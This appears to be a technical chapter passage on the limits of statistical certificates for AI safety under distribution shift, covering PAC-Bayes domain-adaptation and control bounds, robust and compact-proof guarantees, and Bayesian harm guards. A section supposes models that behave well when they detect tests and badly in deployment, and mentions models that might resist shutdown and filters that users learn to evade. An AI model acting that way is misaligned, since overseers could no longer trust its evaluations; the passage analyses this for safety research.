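
After a shift, new inputs are often plentiful while labels are scarce. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, studied what a labelled sample from D and an unlabelled one from D′ can guarantee. They start from an identity for stochastic classifiers with two labels:

R(Q) = ½·d(Q) + e(Q).

Here d(Q) is the probability that two classifiers drawn independently from Q disagree on a fresh input, and e(Q) is the probability that both are wrong. The pair makes one error when they disagree and two when both are wrong, so their expected number of errors, 2R(Q), is d(Q) + 2e(Q). We can measure disagreement on the new inputs without labels.

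Writing d′ and e′ for the same quantities under D′, their first bound is

R′(Q) ≤ R(Q) + ½·|d′(Q) − d(Q)| + |e′(Q) − e(Q)|.

Germain and colleagues then use PAC-Bayes to bound the risk and the disagreements using the two samples. But the last term depends on labels from D′. They assume it is small and neglect it in practice. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that nobody can control or estimate it without such labels.

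This term can account for the entire change in risk. If a classifier has a risk of 5%, with d = 0.04 and e = 0.03, and every correct label flips while the inputs stay the same, the true risk rises to 95%. The disagreement doesn't change, so the measurable part of the bound stays at 5%. For a single fixed network, the bound is circular. The network never disagrees with itself, so d is zero, e equals its risk, and the inequality reduces to R′ ≤ R + |R′ − R|.

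Their second bound multiplies instead of adding. In its simplest form it is

R′(Q) ≤ ½·d′(Q) + W·e(Q) + η,

where W now covers only examples that D can produce, and η is at most the probability under D′ of all the others. In the same example with W = 5, suppose that the classifiers disagree on 6% of the new inputs and that η is zero. The bound is then 0.03 + 0.15, or 18%, whereas multiplying the whole risk by five gives 25%. The improvement comes from measuring disagreement directly on the new inputs, so that only the joint errors need the factor of five. For a fixed network, the formula becomes W·R + η, which extends the earlier correction to inputs that D could never have produced.

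Using the bound still requires values for W and η. Germain and colleagues suggest estimating both from unlabelled data when only the frequencies of the inputs change and each input keeps its correct label. This may be feasible when each input is a few measurements, but it is very hard when the inputs are long conversations. They also point out that a learning algorithm can treat W as an adjustable setting. Tuning W can produce a better classifier for the new inputs, but it gives no certificate because the tuned value is not a proven limit.

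### Whole environments as examples

A robot's camera images depend on one another and on where the robot has already driven, so they aren't an i.i.d. sample even if the world never changes. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) avoid this problem by treating a whole environment, such as a room full of obstacles, as one example. They run a policy (a rule that turns sensor readings into actions) in each training environment and record a loss between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The PAC-Bayes theorem then applies unchanged, with n as the number of environments. Treating whole documents as examples solved the same problem for language models.

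In one experiment, a simulated vehicle had to drive among 20 to 40 cylinders, and the posterior was a distribution over 50 simple steering policies. With 100 training environments, the certified collision rate was 17.8% at 99% confidence, while the true rate was about 8.7%. With 1,000 environments, the figures were 12.1% and 8.8%. For a robot arm controlled by a neural network and trained on 2,000 objects, the guaranteed success rate in grasping new objects was 70.6%.

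Majumdar and colleagues also used 1,000 simulated environments to certify policies for a small drone, guaranteeing that at least 88.6% of its flights would avoid collisions. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. This agrees with the guarantee but is weak evidence for it, because two failures in 20 flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% at 95% confidence. The certificate covers only the simulator's environments, so applying it to real flights requires assuming that the simulation matches them.

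The approach makes the guarantee more relevant to deployment in new places, but it makes the sample much smaller. Suppose an AI agent has taken a million actions at 20 companies, and we want to know how it will behave at other companies. We have 20 examples instead of a million. Even if the agent never caused a serious failure at any of the 20, the exact test bound on the share of companies where it would cause one is 14%. The 20 must also be a random sample of the companies that will use the agent, but early customers tend to be unusual.

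### The worst distribution within a given distance

Another remedy is to certify a predictor for every distribution within some distance of D. Majumdar and colleagues do this for all D′ whose KL divergence from D, KL(D′‖D), is at most B. They combine two constraints. The PAC-Bayes theorem limits the collision rate c under D, and the rate c′ under D′ must satisfy

kl(c′‖c) ≤ B.

This holds because reducing each environment to "collision" or "no collision" can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. The robust certificate is the largest c′ that satisfies both constraints.

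They tested this with obstacles that were mostly small in training but evenly spread over all sizes in deployment. The average obstacle radius grew by 11 cm, or 41% of the robot's radius. They could calculate the divergence, 0.0819, because they had specified both distributions. The table compares the robust certificate with ordinary ones computed from each distribution.

| Training environments | Old distribution, ordinary certificate | New distribution, robust certificate from old environments | New distribution, ordinary certificate from new environments |
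|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.7% | 27.6% | 17.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.9% | 23.8% | 13.8% |
| 5,000 | 7.0% | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| 10,000 | 6.6% | 18.5% | 9.6% |

The true collision rate under the new distribution was about 8% throughout. Adding environments from the old distribution can't bring the robust certificate down to that level. For a policy that collides in 5.5% of the old environments, the second constraint alone allows a collision rate of about 17% in the new ones, however large the sample. This is because the certificate has to cover the worst distribution in the ball, and the one with larger obstacles is not the worst. Training on 500 environments from the new distribution gave a better guarantee than 10,000 from the old one.

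For a safety judge with a certificate of 16.9%, the same B would give 33.6%. But we can't calculate B, because nobody has written down the distribution of real conversations. The divergence is infinite if deployment can produce even one input that the benchmark could not.

The Wasserstein distance avoids infinite values by measuring how far, on average, we would have to move inputs to turn D into D′. A new input adds little if it lies close to an old one. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) derives a PAC-Bayes bound for the worst distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of D, under a regularity condition. The simplest condition of this kind is that the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. In that case

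R′(h) ≤ R(h) + L·ρ.

This assumption suits some control problems, where a slightly stronger gust of wind pushes a vehicle slightly further off course, but it fits a judge's verdicts badly, because adding the word "not" can turn a safe instruction into a dangerous one. Even in control, it excludes common cases such as squared costs, which are not Lipschitz. Herceg (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control*, describes earlier work with Antunes on distribution shift as relying heavily on a Lipschitz loss. The newer paper covers squared costs, but its guarantee holds only for new disturbances from the same distribution.

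If the ball is centred on the sample instead of on D, its radius must be large enough to include D. *Concave Certificates* (2026) points out that in d dimensions this radius shrinks only as n^(−1/d). With 100 dimensions, halving it would take 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as many examples. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* centres the ball on the unknown D and uses PAC-Bayes to account for the sampling error, so ρ has to cover only the shift, though the user still has to supply it.

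### Labelled examples from the new distribution

With labelled examples from D′, the problem becomes much easier. Zhu and colleagues, who certified language models trained on automatically checked rewards, prove a bound for this case. The model must be chosen independently of the new examples. With m′ new prompts, k answers to each and rewards of 0 or 1, the expected reward under D′ is at least the measured average minus

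(1 + 1/√k)·√( ln(2/δ) / 2m′ ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The length of the model's description no longer appears, because no one used these examples to choose the model. What remains is Hoeffding's bound for a held-out test, with an allowance for the randomness of the answers. For 4,096 prompts, 64 answers to each and δ = 0.05, the margin is 2.4 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues applied the bound to models trained in one of their four domains and tested in another. All 12 combinations gave non-vacuous guarantees, and nine exceeded the original model's accuracy in the new domain. Training on mathematics helped in all three other domains, but mathematics was the hardest to improve by training on another domain. These results required a program that could score answers in each new domain. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds fail under a shift if there is no labelled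 data from the new domain.

Lamb and colleagues likewise recommend recomputing a judge's certificate after the distribution changes, which takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution. If the judge stays fixed, this sample is also a test set, so an ordinary test-set bound is enough. A PAC-Bayes bound becomes useful again only if someone retrains the judge on the new labels.

The main difficulty is getting the labels. Certifying an error rate of at most 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 correctly labelled examples on which the chatbot makes no errors. If the chatbot changes every month, someone has to label another 3,000 examples each month, and the new version can't be certified until it has produced the outputs to be labelled.

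### What a sample for alignment would have to contain

Such a guarantee could cover alignment, meaning that an AI system pursues the aims its developers intend, only if alignment could be expressed as a measurable loss. It is easy to record whether a robot hit an obstacle, but a transcript may not show whether a model gave its real reason for a recommendation, or whether it would resist being shut down if it had the means. If the loss instead measures a substitute, such as a reviewer's approval, the certificate limits only how often the reviewer disapproves.

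The sample would also have to represent the situations that matter, and some of these may not exist yet. If no company has let an AI system run its servers without supervision, nobody can draw a random sample of such cases. Researchers can build simulations, but as with the drone, the certificate then covers the simulator's distribution, and neither the W nor the TV distance between that distribution and the real one is known.

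Deployment can itself change the distribution. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to produce outputs that a certified judge approves. Training then favours safe outputs, but also unsafe ones that the judge misses. These unsafe outputs may have been very rare in the sample, and training makes them more common. This is close to the worst case for the multiplicative correction, which assumes that all the extra probability falls on inputs where the predictor fails. Lamb and colleagues exclude this case by requiring a fixed generator. Users who learn which wordings get past a filter have a similar effect even if the generator never changes.

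### Behaviour that depends on being tested

A certificate from test conversations also relies on the model behaving the same way in tests as in real use. The model's weights are the same in both, but its inputs differ, and test inputs may contain clues such as an implausible company name or a task that looks designed to elicit bad behavior. If the model responds to these clues, it can behave well in every test and badly in deployment, where signs of real use trigger the bad behavior as the phrase did in the rare-phrase example.

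Suppose researchers repeat a safety test with a newer version of a model. The new version misbehaves less often than the old one, but it also writes more often that it is being tested. Researchers can't tell from the failure rate alone whether the new version behaves better in general or only in situations that it takes to be tests.

Such statements can show that a certificate doesn't carry over to deployment. If a model writes in 70% of test conversations and 10% of real ones that it is in a test, the total variation distance between the two settings is at least the difference between these rates, 0.6. A certified failure rate of at most 1% in tests then guarantees, at best, a failure rate of at most 61% in deployment. The model may still behave well in deployment, but the certificate can't rule out that it misbehaves. The absence of such statements proves little, since a model could respond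 to the clues without mentioning them.

A better sample would come from deployment itself. Suppose a company picks 3,000 of a day's million outputs at random, after the model has produced them, and experts find no failures in the sample. With 95% confidence, at most about 1 in 1,000 of that day's outputs were failures. This holds regardless of how the inputs were distributed, and even if the model's outputs depended on one another, because the random selection replaces the i.i.d. assumption. It also holds if the model has information about the audit policy, as long as nothing reveals which outputs the company will pick. But the guarantee covers a day that is already over, depends on the experts recognizing failures, and comes too late if one failure is a catastrophe.

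### Proofs about the weights

Some researchers aim for guarantees that need no sample. The simplest method is to run the model on every possible input, which is feasible only for very small problems. A model that picks the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63 has about 16.8 million possible inputs, but a language model with GPT-2's vocabulary has about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of just 20 tokens.

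Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for shorter proofs using mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations that a network's weights carry out. Understanding how a network solves a task can let researchers treat many inputs together instead of checking each one. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that pick the largest number in a list. Each proof gives a lower limit on accuracy over all inputs, with no failure probability δ.

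Shorter proofs generally gave looser limits, but for proofs of similar length, a more faithful account of the network's mechanism gave a tighter limit. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that no explanation covered. A proof has to allow for the worst case of this apparent noise, and the worst cases accumulate across the steps of the computation. Compression bounds also need a concise account of the network, but the evidence of its accuracy still has to come from a sample.

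In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) extended the method to one-hidden-layer networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times faster than checking every input and certified an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. The task has only 14,400 possible inputs, so it is still very far from a language model.

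A compact proof relies on an exact description of the possible inputs and their correct answers, rather than on i.i.d. data. A shift in input frequencies is then less of a problem, because we can recalculate the bound for the new frequencies or try to prove that the network is right on every input. But this requires a mathematical definition of a correct answer, which we have for finding the largest number but not for giving a harmless answer.

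### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. When certainty isn't achievable, the proof can instead give an upper limit on the probability of harm.

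Such a proof could cover situations that have never occurred, which no sample can do. It depends on the world model being accurate or erring on the side of caution. If the model's probabilities for whole courses of events are within a total variation distance ε of the true ones, the additive correction means that a proven limit of p on the probability of harm guarantees only a limit of p + ε in reality. If ε is 1%, proving a limit of one in a billion is hardly better than proving one in a thousand.

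Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that this makes strong guarantees about the physical world unrealistic in the near term. A proof concerns symbols, and the most worrying threats involve biological and social systems that nobody can model in enough detail. Even a perfect model would need precise measurements of its starting conditions. The objection has less force for purely digital tasks. Engineers can already prove that certain programs never access memory they shouldn't, because the rules of the programming language supply most of the world model. However, most of the harms that motivate the proposal happen outside the computer.

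### A Bayesian limit on harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start with a list of theories about the world, each with a prior probability, instead of requiring a single correct world model. They update these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. Before an agent acts, a guard calculates the probability that the action will cause harm under each theory that is still plausible, and blocks the action if any of these is too high.

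The observations need not be independent or come from one distribution. Suppose that the true theory is on the list with prior probability p, and let w be its current posterior probability. If the true theory generates the observations, 1/w starts at 1/p and on average never rises from one observation to the next. A version of Markov's inequality for such sequences states that 1/w ever reaches 1/(δp) with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

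w > δ·p at all times.

The true theory then always has a posterior probability above δp, so the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability of harm under any theory above that threshold.

For example, if p is one in a million and δ is 5%, the guard has to check every theory with a posterior probability above 1 in 20 million, and it blocks the action if any of them predicts disaster. This protects against dangers that the data have not yet ruled out, but it may also block many harmless actions. As evidence accumulates, more false theories fall below the threshold and the guard becomes less restrictive.

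This argument resembles the PAC-Bayes proof but relies more on the prior. In PAC-Bayes, a badly chosen prior makes the certificate larger but not false. Here, the guarantee is void if the prior gives the true theory no probability, and weaker if it gives less than assumed. Nobody can check p, the probability the prior gives the true theory, without knowing which theory is true. Each theory must also assign a probability to harm, so the developers still have to define harm.

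*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea. It proposes a "Scientist AI", which explains observations and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals of its own, and suggests using it as a guard for AI agents. No computer can do exact Bayesian updating over a rich set of theories, so a neural network would have to approximate it. The guarantee then also needs a bound on the network's errors in the unfamiliar situations where the guard matters most. A certificate computed from the network's training data would cover those situations only if they came from the same distribution as that data.
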